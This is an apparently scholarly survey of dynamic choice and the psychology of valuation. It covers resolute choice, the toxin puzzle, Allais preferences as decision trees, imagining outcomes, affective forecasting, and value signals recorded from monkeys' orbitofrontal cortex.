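Sophisticated Ann misses a beer that would have done her no harm. She could do better by ordering one beer, resolving to stop there, and keeping the resolution. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one, so he didn't count this strategy as rational. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists had studied precommitment but neglected self-control itself.

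### The toxin puzzle

Ann's preference changes and then changes back, but in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), preferences stay the same throughout. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you may change your mind once the money is in the bank.

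A purely forward-looking agent can't earn this money, even though she would gladly be ill for a day to get it. Tomorrow afternoon she will either have the million dollars or not, and drinking won't change that. Either way she will be better off not drinking, so she won't drink. She can work this out tonight, and she can't intend to do something she is sure she won't do. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, since somebody with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill her if she doesn't drink the toxin.

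In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) point out that an ordinary decision tree can't represent the billionaire's offer, because the tree attaches payoffs to sequences of actions and chance events, whereas the billionaire pays for an intention. They extend the model to include such payments, and trace the puzzle to a conflict between acting as one intended and maximising one's payoff.

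### Should she drink?

Kavka's answer is that one can't intend to drink, at least without a trick. He compares intentions to beliefs. Beliefs depend on evidence, so a large reward for believing that it is raining isn't enough to make someone believe it. Intentions similarly depend on reasons for the act, and the million is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Kavka allows an exception for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. They would have a reason to drink, but they lack the seventh feature, outcome-only valuation, because they care about how they act as well as about the outcome.

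The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person could intend to drink the toxin, and that she should then drink it. In his view, she assesses whole plans and carries one out as long as this leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The plan to drink meets this standard because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Someone who accepts the standard expects to drink, so she can sincerely intend to, and she gets paid. The standard doesn't require her to do everything she has said she will do. She should drop a threat that has failed, for example, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

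McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended a related policy called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and follows it even when she would later prefer something else. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, compares the policies using an example by the economist Peter Hammond, about a person who would like to try a drug and stop but knows he will become addicted. The naive chooser becomes an addict, the sophisticated one never starts, and the resolute one tries the drug and then stops. The example makes resolute choice look attractive, but also shows it may require an ability the person doesn't have.

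Bratman appealed to future regret to defend Ann's resolution without having to recommend drinking the toxin. Ann should keep to her plan of stopping at one beer, because later in the evening she will be glad if she does and sorry if she has a second. Someone in the toxin case should not drink, because the money is already hers and she would regret drinking.

These verdicts seem right, but regret can't just be one more consequence for Ann to weigh at seven o'clock. Suppose avoiding regret at ten is worth 30 to her then. At seven that adds only 30/(1 + 3) = 7.5 to the 50 for the book, and the total of 57.5 is still less than the 60 for the beer. Bratman therefore needs the later regret to count for more than its discounted value. He argues that someone who sees herself as a single person through time has to care about how her future self will look back on the choice. A strictly forward-looking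 chooser can reply that the 7.5 already reflects how much she cares about that.

The philosopher Richard Holton (not the Holton of the fishing game) observes that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. At seven o'clock Ann may sincerely believe that the second beer is the better choice, so she can't rely on her judgement to resist it. As Bruxvoort explains, Holton takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let that first intention be deflected. He argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution when facing the temptations it was meant to overcome. If Ann doesn't reconsider, she has no new judgement to act against. This argument gives less support to drinking the toxin, because nothing will distort a person's judgement tomorrow afternoon and so she has no similar reason to avoid reconsidering.

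Alida Liberman objects that the second intention should give way as easily as the first. Someone who thinks another beer is worth having will also think it worthwhile to drop the resolution against it. She proposes replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, but Bruxvoort thinks temptation can overwhelm that desire too. Bruxvoort also warns that keeping every resolution is a poor way to be effective, since an athlete who never departs from a training plan may get injured. She thinks the most rational way to resist temptation is to become someone who doesn't feel it.

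In practice, people often do something closer to Strotz's precommitment than to resolute choice. In the marshmallow experiments, where children could have a better treat if they waited, many of those who succeeded sang, played or fell asleep. Koi, in *Attention and self-control* (2026), describes these strategies and others, such as a student working in the library to stay away from a games console. If only the effort of suppressing an impulse counted as self-control, people who are good at self-control would use less of it than others. Keeping a resolution therefore doesn't show that someone chose against her preferences, since she may have arranged things so that she never had to.

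### The Allais choices as a tree

People can also change their minds about risks, and Shefrin (2025) treats this and procrastination as two forms of the same inconsistency. In Allais's problem, for example, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery a person picks, so she can wait to choose until she knows whether her ticket is one of the first eleven.

```
First tree (lotteries A and B)
  Tickets 12–100 (89%) --- $1 million
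  Tickets 1–11   (11%) --- choose: safe  --- $1 million
                                   risky --- 10/11: $5 million

1/11: nothing

Second tree (lotteries C and D)
  Tickets 12–100 (89%) --- nothing
  Tickets 1–11   (11%) --- choose: safe  --- $1 million
                                   risky --- 10/11: $5 million

1/11: nothing
```

In the first tree, planning to play safe amounts to picking A, and planning to take the risk amounts to picking B. In the second tree, the same plans amount to picking C and D. Someone with the usual preferences, for A over B and D over C, will therefore plan to play safe in the first tree and take the risk in the second. But once she reaches the choice, the remaining possible outcomes are the same in both trees.

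This conflict leads to a general argument for independence. Take any lotteries X, Y and Z. With probability p the agent will get to choose between X and Y, and otherwise she gets Z. Three principles connect her preferences:

1. Forward-looking choice: when she gets to choose, she takes X exactly if she would take X over Y with no chance event beforehand. Economists call this separability.
2. Sticking to the plan: she takes X exactly if that is what she planned.
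3. Treating equivalent trees alike: she plans to take X exactly if she would pick the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z over pY + (1 − p)Z on paper.

Together, these imply the independence axiom: she prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers the first mixture to the second, whatever Z and p are.

Hammond published an argument of this kind in 1988 and updated it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). In the updated version, an agent's behavior in every finite decision tree must be explainable as choosing desirable consequences. When she reaches a later point in a tree, she treats what remains as a new tree. Hammond proves that her preferences must then be complete and transitive and satisfy independence. Adding continuity gives a utility function. Completeness follows almost directly from his assumption that at least one option is always acceptable.

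Hammond illustrates this mistake with an example from Savage. A man is about to buy a car for a little over $2,100. A radio would add $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car, so he is tempted. Then he realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond thinks a rational person avoids consequences she can predict she will have reason to regret in this way.

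### Which principle to give up

Anyone with Allais's preferences has to reject at least one of the three principles. Suppose she would take the sure million if she faced the final choice by itself. The three kinds of chooser then behave as follows:

| Chooser | First tree | Second tree | Principle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans safe, takes safe | Plans risky, takes safe | Sticking to the plan |
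| Sophisticated | Plans safe, takes safe | Plans safe, takes safe | Treating equivalent trees alike |
| Resolute | Plans safe, takes safe | Plans risky, takes risky | Forward-looking choice |

The sophisticated chooser prefers D to C when she compares the two lotteries directly. In the second tree she settles for C, because she predicts that she would take the safe option when the time came. The resolute chooser gets the lottery she prefers in both trees, but only because she lets the 89 tickets that can no longer come up affect her choice.

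Mark Machina, who also rejects forward-looking choice, argued that this isn't always strange. In his example, a mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abbie or Ben gets a treat, and Abbie wins. Ben can point out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abbie the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she ignores the past, she will never hand over the treat. She can sensibly answer that Ben has already had his chance.

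Rejecting the principle also makes planning harder. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that Bellman's principle doesn't hold for a resolute agent. A resolute traveller can't first decide what to do at the bridge and then work backwards, because the best choice there may depend on risks she has already survived.

Experiments suggest that people ignore past risks, at least when they have made no resolution. In *Are Bygones Bygones?* (2010), Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer offered people a choice between £8 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £14. Some chose immediately, while others first had to survive a 75 percent risk of winning nothing. With that risk included, the options amount to a 25 percent chance of £8 and a 20 percent chance of £14, so people with common-ratio preferences who chose as Machina suggests should have gambled more often after surviving.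 The researchers found no evidence that the earlier risk made a difference. But nobody had asked the participants to make a plan, so they had no resolution to keep.

*Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested four principles of choice over time and found that people violated "timing independence", roughly the assumption that people make the same choice whether they commit themselves before a risk or decide after it. *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso) also found that people weren't indifferent to the timing. Resolute choosers should be indifferent, since they do what they would have committed themselves to. With lotteries, then, people look more like Strotz's naive or sophisticated planners than resolute choosers, whereas on the way to a restaurant their earlier choice of goal mattered a great deal.

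### If resolute choice is rational

People's failure to be resolute with lotteries doesn't settle whether they should be. If resolute choice is rational, one premise of Hammond's argument is false, and an agent could keep her Allais preferences, make plans and carry them out without defeating her own purposes. Holton's weaker view raises a similar problem, because if it can be rational for Ann not to reconsider her plan, what she would prefer if she did needn't determine what she does. None of this shows that the independence axiom is false, and there are other arguments for it, including money-pump arguments. But forward-looking choice would need its own defence before it could support the axiom.

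One defence is that acting against one's present preferences is irrational. Gustafsson (2020) uses this claim in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* to argue against Allais's preferences. Suppose a woman would pay a dollar to get A rather than B, and a dollar to get D rather than C. A coin toss decides which pair she is offered. She pays whichever way it lands, so she has a 50 percent chance of $1 million, a 5 percent chance of $5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing, minus a dollar. If she had planned to take B or C instead, she would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

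A resolute chooser can make that plan and carry it out. But if the coin lands on the first pair, she has to take B when she would now rather pay for A. Gustafsson thinks she would then be freely acting against her own interests. Her defenders can answer that she avoids a certain loss that a chooser who follows her preferences at each step would suffer. The critic's best reply is that this shows only that being resolute is useful, which doesn't give her a reason to take B, just as the usefulness of being able to intend to drink the toxin doesn't give anyone a reason to drink it.

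The reply is convincing about the toxin, because the person who drinks it never wants to be ill for nothing. It is weaker in Ann's case, because she prefers the second beer only briefly. Anyone who says she acts against her interests by refusing it has to explain why her interests are whatever she prefers at seven o'clock. The coin toss is harder to judge, because the woman has two lasting preferences, one for A over B and one for the plan that saves a dollar, and she can't act on both.

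Another defence of forward-looking choice is that the resolution changes what the agent prefers. After resolving to stop at one beer, Ann may want to keep her word to herself more than she wants a second beer. If so, she follows her present preferences by refusing it. This is probably true of some people, including those who take pride in keeping promises to themselves. But then planning has changed the value of an outcome, so their utilities aren't fixed in advance, and having the beer after resolving not to counts as a different outcome from just having it.

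That distinction is a problem for the argument from trees. If taking the safe million after planning to gamble is a different outcome from taking it as planned, the final choices in Allais's two trees no longer have the same possible outcomes. A person can then play safe in one and gamble in the other without violating independence. The defence keeps forward-looking choice, but the argument no longer rules out the choices that first made people doubt independence.

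## Imagining outcomes before choosing

In the arguments about resolutions, the decision tree was already given. Ann knows that she can have a second beer or read her book, and roughly how much she would enjoy each. Often a person has to work this out by imagining what she could do, what might happen, and how she would feel about it. For her planning to have expected-utility structure, her imagination has to supply options and outcomes with probabilities, and her beliefs have to stay separate from her values.

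### Which options come to mind

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had thirty seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had crossed their minds, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how good it would be that evening.

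Of the dishes that came to mind, 66 percent scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49 percent scored above the middle for that evening. Of the dishes people chose, 85 percent scored above the middle for that evening. People apparently thought of food they generally liked, then rejected what they couldn't eat that evening.

Dishes differ in many ways, so Morris and colleagues repeated the test with the months of the year. People first learned a randomly assigned number of points, from 1 to 12, for each month. Then they had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet (May is the best answer). People knew the points were now irrelevant, but months with more points still came to mind more often, though the effect was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds of thinking of a 12-point month were about 1.4 times the odds for a 1-point month.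 A month's points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it after it came to mind.

Morris and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage model. In the first stage, a few candidates come to mind according to a stored value, which reflects how well each has turned out in the past, much like the model-free values in the two-step task. In the second, the person works out how good each candidate is in the present situation.

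They also simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions to see when this method works well. The agent has 1,025 units of time, and it takes one unit to evaluate an action and 25 to carry one out. If it evaluates every action, it finds the best one but can act only once. If it relies on stored values alone, it can act 41 times, but often badly. With five candidates per choice, it needs 30 units each time and can act 34 times. When stored values were an imperfect guide to present ones, the agent gained the most reward by considering between 2 and 12 candidates. People in the dinner experiments typically reported two to four candidates.

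Good possibilities also come to mind when people have nothing to decide. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked people for the first number they thought of for each of 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Other people estimated the average or the ideal. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number lay between the average and the ideal, twice as many as expected by chance.

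In a second experiment, 400 people learned about an invented hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. The first number that came to mind afterwards averaged 60 minutes among people who had learned flubbing was healthy, and 34 among those who had learned it was unhealthy. A model predicted these answers better when it multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was than when it added the two. An amount mostly had to be both common and good to come to mind.

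The same people also estimated the average amount of flubbing they had seen. Their estimates averaged 49 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 41 when it was not, although the amounts were the same. The difference suggests that their values influenced their beliefs, but they gave this estimate just after naming the first number that came to mind, so they may have started from that number and not adjusted far enough.

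In general, value may not determine what comes to mind. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, point out that people asked to name a crime are more likely to think of murder than jaywalking. They propose that things come to mind because of the features people use to represent the category, and that for dinners those features happen to correlate with being good. Across seven categories, features that people found easy to search by, such as how dangerous a zoo animal is, also tended to predict which items came to mind (a correlation of 0.61). Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes a later experiment in which people chose one zoo animal to show to children who were afraid of large animals. Large, dangerous animals came to mind first, and people then settled on something cute.

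On either account, the options people think of depend on the past and the category as well as the present problem. These experiments don't show whether people weigh those options the way expected utility requires, since neither the dinners nor the months involved any chance.

### Imagining the extremes

An option usually has far too many possible outcomes for a person to go through, so she could imagine a few and average their utilities. If she imagines each outcome with the probability that it would really happen, the average will be right in the long run, but a small sample can easily miss an important outcome. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) gives the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A person would have to imagine 51 games to be 99.99 percent sure of imagining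 at least one death.

They propose that people instead imagine an outcome o with probability

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |Δu(o)|

where Δu(o) is how much better or worse off the person would be with that outcome than if she had chosen the alternative. In roulette, death is so much worse than anything else that it is almost certainly the first outcome she imagines.

One of their examples is a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1, offered against a sure $1. If utility equals dollars, winning is $98 better than the sure dollar and losing is $2 worse. The gamble's expected advantage is 0.1 × 98 − 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 − 1.8 = $8, so she should take it. The formula gives winning a weight of 9.8 and losing a weight of 1.8, so she imagines winning 9.8/(9.8 + 1.8) ≈ 84 percent of the time.

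Here is what happens if she imagines only one outcome and acts on it:

| | Imagines outcomes by probability | Imagines outcomes by probability × extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of imagining the win | 10% | 84% |
| Average estimate of the gamble's advantage | $8 | $82 |
| Chance of taking the gamble | 10% | 84% |

The second method usually gets the choice right but exaggerates how good the gamble is. If she imagines many outcomes, she can correct the exaggeration by giving each a weight of 1/|Δu|, so that the extreme ones count for less. Her estimate then approaches

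(0.845 − 0.155) / (0.845/98 + 0.155/2) = 8

which is correct. With only a few draws, most of the exaggeration remains.

She doesn't need the correction if she only wants to choose. She can count how many imagined outcomes favour the gamble and how many favour the sure dollar. On average, the share favouring the gamble equals its expected gains divided by the combined size of its expected gains and losses, which is more than half exactly when the gamble has the higher expected utility. With enough draws, someone who counts this way will choose the option with the higher expected utility without multiplying probabilities by utilities or adding up the results.

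This method lets her values distort her beliefs. If she judges how likely an outcome is by how readily she imagines it, she will overestimate the likelihood of extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Lieder and colleagues tested this by asking people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder about 160-fold and divorce by 27 percent, and underestimated by about half how many people had moved home.

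Murder is also very rare, and people have more room to overestimate a rare event than a common one. But Lieder and colleagues cite memory experiments in which people recalled extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, a 2026 study, similarly found that when people thought back over a risky option, they usually recalled the extreme outcome first.

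People don't always give too much weight to an outcome they remember easily. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned about risks by experience chose as though rare outcomes were even rarer than they were, as in the button-pressing experiment by Hertwig and colleagues. They neglected a rare outcome less if it was also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. Lieder and colleagues suppose that each experience leaves a memory trace whose strength depends on how extreme the experience was, so a traveller who has never missed an important train would have no trace of missing one.

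### Predicting how it will feel

A person may value an outcome by imagining being in it and noticing how she feels. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call such predictions of feeling affective forecasts, and have argued that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. In a 2003 study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, students whose university assigned them to dormitories at random expected to be much happier in the attractive ones. A year later, students in attractive and unattractive dormitories were about equally happy. They had apparently thought about the buildings and too little about friends and daily life, which differed much less between dormitories than the buildings did.

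Other psychologists, including Linda Levine, have argued that part of this bias comes from how people interpret the questions. Someone who has just been asked about a dormitory may think a question about her general happiness is about her happiness with the dormitory. Gilbert and Wilson reply that the bias remains when the questions are clear.

Wrong forecasts don't by themselves conflict with expected utility, which requires consistent preferences but not accurate predictions of happiness. A student who exaggerated every difference in happiness by the same factor would still make the same choices, because multiplying all utilities by a positive constant doesn't change how the options rank. The error matters when it is uneven. For example, a student who exaggerates how much she will enjoy a building but not how much its rent will bother her will pay too much to live there.

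### Imagining the future and waiting for it

Imagination can also change what people prefer. Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, had people choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. During some choices, they saw cues for events in their own lives. The cues made them more willing to wait, and the effect was larger in those who reported more vivid imagery.

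Two meta-analyses have since confirmed the effect. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2021), in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles, many on money and others on health choices such as food and smoking. Imagining the future made choices more patient by 0.44 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.55). If patience follows a bell curve, about 67 percent of people who imagine the future are more patient than the average person who doesn't. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* pooled 47 studies and found a similar effect of 0.52. Recalling the past seems to do less. In three experiments, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, found that remembering events from their lives did not consistently make people less impatient.

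One explanation is that people normally have only a vague idea of what a later reward will be worth to them, and imagining the future gives them a better one. Expected utility can accommodate that, because new information may change a choice without changing the chooser's utilities. Another is that imagining a pleasant future directly makes later rewards more attractive, in which case planning changes the utilities it is supposed to work with.

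Rösch and colleagues found a stronger effect when the imagined event was related to the delayed choice, which fits the first reading, and when the event was positive, which fits the second better. Some of the studies let people imagine any future event they liked. Looking forward to a friend's wedding gives someone no information about what ten euros will buy in two months, but it might remind her that she will want money then.

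A different kind of study gives the second reading more support. According to *Imagine Before You Decide*, people became slightly more likely to choose an option after imagining it, even when the experimenters had matched the options for how much people liked them beforehand. If people usually just learned more about an option by imagining it, they should turn against it about as often as they come to favor it. So the order in which a person happens to think about her options could affect which one she chooses, at least when she starts out almost indifferent.

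### Does imagining replace weighing?

According to Vogt's *Deliberative Imagination* (2026), the philosopher Bence Nanay argues that people make decisions by imagining themselves in the situations each choice would lead to and comparing those situations. He thinks philosophers of action wrongly assume that people instead compare how likely each action is to satisfy their desires, given their beliefs. He also thinks this use of imagination is a poor method, "extremely unlikely to yield the optimal outcome reliably", because people are bad at imagining their future selves.

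If Nanay is right that decisions generally work this way, people who can't imagine their future should have trouble making choices about it. Rösch and colleagues describe patients with amnesia whose brain damage severely impairs this ability. These patients discount later rewards no more steeply than other people do. Encouraging people to imagine the future usually makes them more willing to wait for a reward, but it doesn't have this effect on these patients. So imagination can affect such choices, but people can apparently make them without it. Nanay could answer that choosing between two sums of money requires less imagination than choosing a career.

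Choosing by imagining outcomes is also compatible with weighing beliefs and desires. In Lieder and colleagues' model, a person only imagines outcomes and counts how many favour each option, but she imagines likely outcomes and important outcomes more often. Her beliefs and desires therefore affect her choice by determining what she imagines. To show that imagination replaces them, Nanay would need cases where people's choices follow what they imagined and not what they believe and want.

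Vogt thinks Nanay is too pessimistic. A person can imagine well enough whether she will manage the stairs to the seventh floor or should take the lift, and many decisions are like this. Reasoning also goes wrong, so errors alone are no reason to distrust imagination. Vogt adds that people also use imagination to understand their present situation, as when someone pictures frogs on her dark patio after rain and steps carefully. What people imagine should change with the evidence, but it doesn't always. Someone who loves a friend may be unable to imagine that the friend betrayed her, while someone who fears betrayal may picture it at once. Desire or fear then affects what seems possible, so beliefs and values are no longer separate.

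### Outcomes nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul raises a more basic problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). According to Vogt, Paul thinks a person decides rationally by imagining herself in possible futures and assigning subjective values to the experiences she would have there. But some experiences are unlike any she has had. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what this will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value by imagining it. Having the child may also change what she cares about. She therefore lacks one of the utilities that the expected-utility formula requires, however accurate her probabilities are.

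The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that she can treat her own utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose that, judging from people like her, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that parenthood will be worth 50 to her and a 40 percent chance that it will be worth −20. Remaining childless is worth 10. Then

EU(child) = 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−20) = 22

and she should have the child. She needs no idea of what it will feel like, only evidence about how much she is likely to value it.

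Paul objects that a woman who decides this way is relying on other people's reports to make a choice that ought to be her own. The objection is serious for an account of how people should make such decisions, but much less so for expected utility, which doesn't say where utilities have to come from. It does matter for the process claim, because if people get their utilities by imagining outcomes, a woman deciding whether to have her first child cannot be getting hers in the usual way.

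Changing preferences are harder for Pettigrew. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that a person should take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose a woman now values having a child at 0 and remaining childless at 10, but as a mother would value them at 40 and 5. Counting only her present and future selves, with weights of 1 − w and w, having a child scores 40w and remaining childless scores 10(1 − w) + 5w. She should have the child if w is more than about 0.22.

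The result depends on the two selves sharing a scale. Multiplying her present utilities by ten doesn't change her present preferences, but it raises the threshold for w from 0.22 to 0.74. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each self a utility function but no way to compare the two. Pettigrew therefore has to add something to the theory to match the scales and set the weights.

### Starting from a fantasy

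In all these cases, a person starts with an option and imagines where it leads. Wentworth (2025), in *(Fantasy) → (Planning)*, describes starting with an imagined outcome and working out how to reach it. After watching the Harry Potter films as a child, he tried to work out how to build a quidditch field, with magnets to hold up the broomsticks. He built prototypes of the flying golden ball, but they didn't work. Adults do the same when they wish they could make their own Covid vaccine and then find out what making one would involve. Wentworth thinks most people usually notice what options are available and judge whether each feels good or bad instead.

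His evidence is introspective, and he may underestimate other people. In the clicking experiments, players looked at the far end of the paths first when the large payoffs were there. But those players could already see every path, while someone with a fantasy has to find out whether any path leads to it.

Ranking given options means asking what each would lead to, whereas planning from a fantasy means asking what would have to happen for it to come true. If the traveller choosing between a bus and a taxi starts instead by picturing herself at lunch with a friend in the next city, she may think of travelling the night before, borrowing a car or asking the friend to come to her. Some of these options may never have occurred to her while she was thinking about how to catch a train. In Morris and colleagues' model, an action that has never worked has no past success to bring it to mind, so a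 fantasy can supply options that past experience would not.

Working backwards is also how one solves the Bellman equation, but that calculation covers every state the agent might reach. Someone with a fantasy picks one attractive state without first asking how likely she is to reach it. She can spend months planning an underwater city before finding out that no one could build it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay suggests that a 16-year-old learns this from experience, while a 40-year-old spots the weakest part of the plan immediately. The 40-year-old wastes less time but, as the commenter also notes, may learn less.

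People use fantasies to find plans, which they wouldn't need to do if they could already compare every possible course of action. They still have to decide whether a plan is worth carrying out. Wentworth chooses food this way. He first imagines exactly what he feels like eating, then searches a map for it. When he recently craved paratha, a flatbread, he couldn't find a good one nearby, so he had to weigh the craving against the journey.

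## Value signals in the brain

Someone who craves paratha but faces a long drive to get it could weigh the food against the effort, which seems to require a common scale, or could picture the drive, lose interest and stay at home. Both processes can lead to the same choice, so it is hard to tell from choices alone whether people use one scale (the fourth feature) or only behave as if they did. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for the scale in the brain, mostly in monkeys choosing between drinks. They have found cells whose firing varies with a drink's value, and they can change a monkey's choices by stimulating the area around those cells. Some neuroscientists doubt that these cells represent values.

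### Trading one juice for another

Researchers can measure how much a monkey values one juice relative to another by letting it choose between different amounts of each. Suppose it prefers juice A to juice B when the amounts are equal. Researchers then offer one drop of A against more and more drops of B until the monkey picks each equally often. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes a session in which this happened at 2.43 drops of B, so a drop of A was worth 2.43 drops of B to that monkey.

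To find this point, they fit a curve to several hundred choices. Leaving out a small effect of which juice appears first, the curve is

P(takes B) = Φ(η × [log(qB/qA) − log ρ])

where qA and qB are the amounts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ is the relative value (here 2.43) and η measures how consistently the monkey chooses. With η at 7.32, as in that session, the monkey takes two drops of B over one of A about 8 percent of the time, and three drops about 94 percent of the time.

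In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys made this kind of choice. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that sorting the cells into three groups, by what they represented, explained the activity better than the many alternatives the researchers tried. The last column below shows what each group would represent if the monkey in the example took three drops of B over one of A, with values measured in drops of A.

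| Cells | What their firing follows | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one particular juice on offer | 1 for A cells, 3/2.43 ≈ 1.23 for B cells |
| Chosen value | The value of whichever juice the monkey takes | 1.23 |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey takes | B |

The firing didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or right, or on which way the monkey had to look to choose it, so these cells seem to represent the drinks rather than the movements used to choose them.

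A single scale would have to cover more than flavour and amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review experiments in which cells in the same region combined amount with delay or with physical effort. In a study by Watson and Platt, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the cells' activity tracked the value implied by that trade. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2019) describes cells that gave a single signal for the combined value of two juices offered together. In rats, however, different cells respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, so a single scale may not exist in every species.

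A common scale also requires trades to be consistent with each other. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A must be worth six of C. This works only if B has the same value whichever juice it is compared with. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that this was true at least in the cells. Those that tracked the value of apple juice fired in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water.

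### Changing choices with a current

Value signals could serve learning or attention without influencing choice. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do influence it by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between two juices. The cells for the two juices are mixed together, so a current can't reach one group without the other. The researchers got around this in two ways, testing each on two monkeys and using three monkeys in all.

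In one experiment, the monkey saw two offers one after the other, for half a second each, and made about 400 choices per session. On roughly half the trials, a strong current of at least 100 microamps disturbed the region during one of the offers. In 29 sessions with current during the first offer, choices shifted toward the second offer. In 25 sessions with current during the second offer, choices shifted toward the first and became less consistent. The current apparently interfered with valuing the offer on the screen.

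The other experiment used a weaker current, 50 microamps, which makes nearby cells fire more. It relied on how offer value cells adjust to the range of values on offer. The cells for a juice span roughly the same range of firing rates whether the best offer of that juice in a session is four drops or ten. The same extra firing should therefore add more value to the juice with the wider range of offers.

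Suppose that, measured in drops of B, the offers of A range in value from 0 to 4 and those of B from 0 to 10. A current that raises firing by 5 percent of its range adds 0.2 to A and 0.5 to B. If the monkey was indifferent between one drop of A and 2.4 of B, it should now be indifferent at x drops, where

2.4 + 0.2 = x + 0.5, so x = 2.1.

The current should make the monkey readier to take B. If A had the wider range, it should do the opposite.

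Over 97 sessions of about 500 choices each, the shift in relative value correlated with the difference in ranges, though only at about 0.34. But the researchers also ran 33 pairs of sessions in which they left the electrode in place, kept the same two juices and changed only the amounts. The shifts usually followed the ranges in these pairs too. That is hard to explain if the current just distracted the monkeys or made one flavour more noticeable.

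In the 2022 study, Ballesta and colleagues used currents of only 5 to 15 microamps, which are unlikely to disturb other regions. During the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two juices, these currents made choices less consistent without changing the juices' relative value. In one session, the monkey preferred eight drops of B to three of A. According to the fitted curves, it chose the three drops of A about 3 percent of the time without the current and 8 percent with it. The same currents had no such effect during the first offer. The region therefore seems to help compare offers as well as value them.

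### Gambles and dopamine

Expected utility theory measures utility from choices between gambles, but the juices in the experiments above were certain. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured utility in two monkeys much as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem suggests. They gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then looked for the sure amount that a monkey valued as much as an even chance of either. On one day it was 0.76 ml, which therefore had a utility of 0.5. The sure amount that matched an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml then had a utility of 0.25, and they repeated the procedure until they had a whole utility curve.

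The curves were steepest in the middle. Both monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when the amounts were large. For each of twelve new gambles, the curves also predicted the sure amount that the monkeys found equally good.

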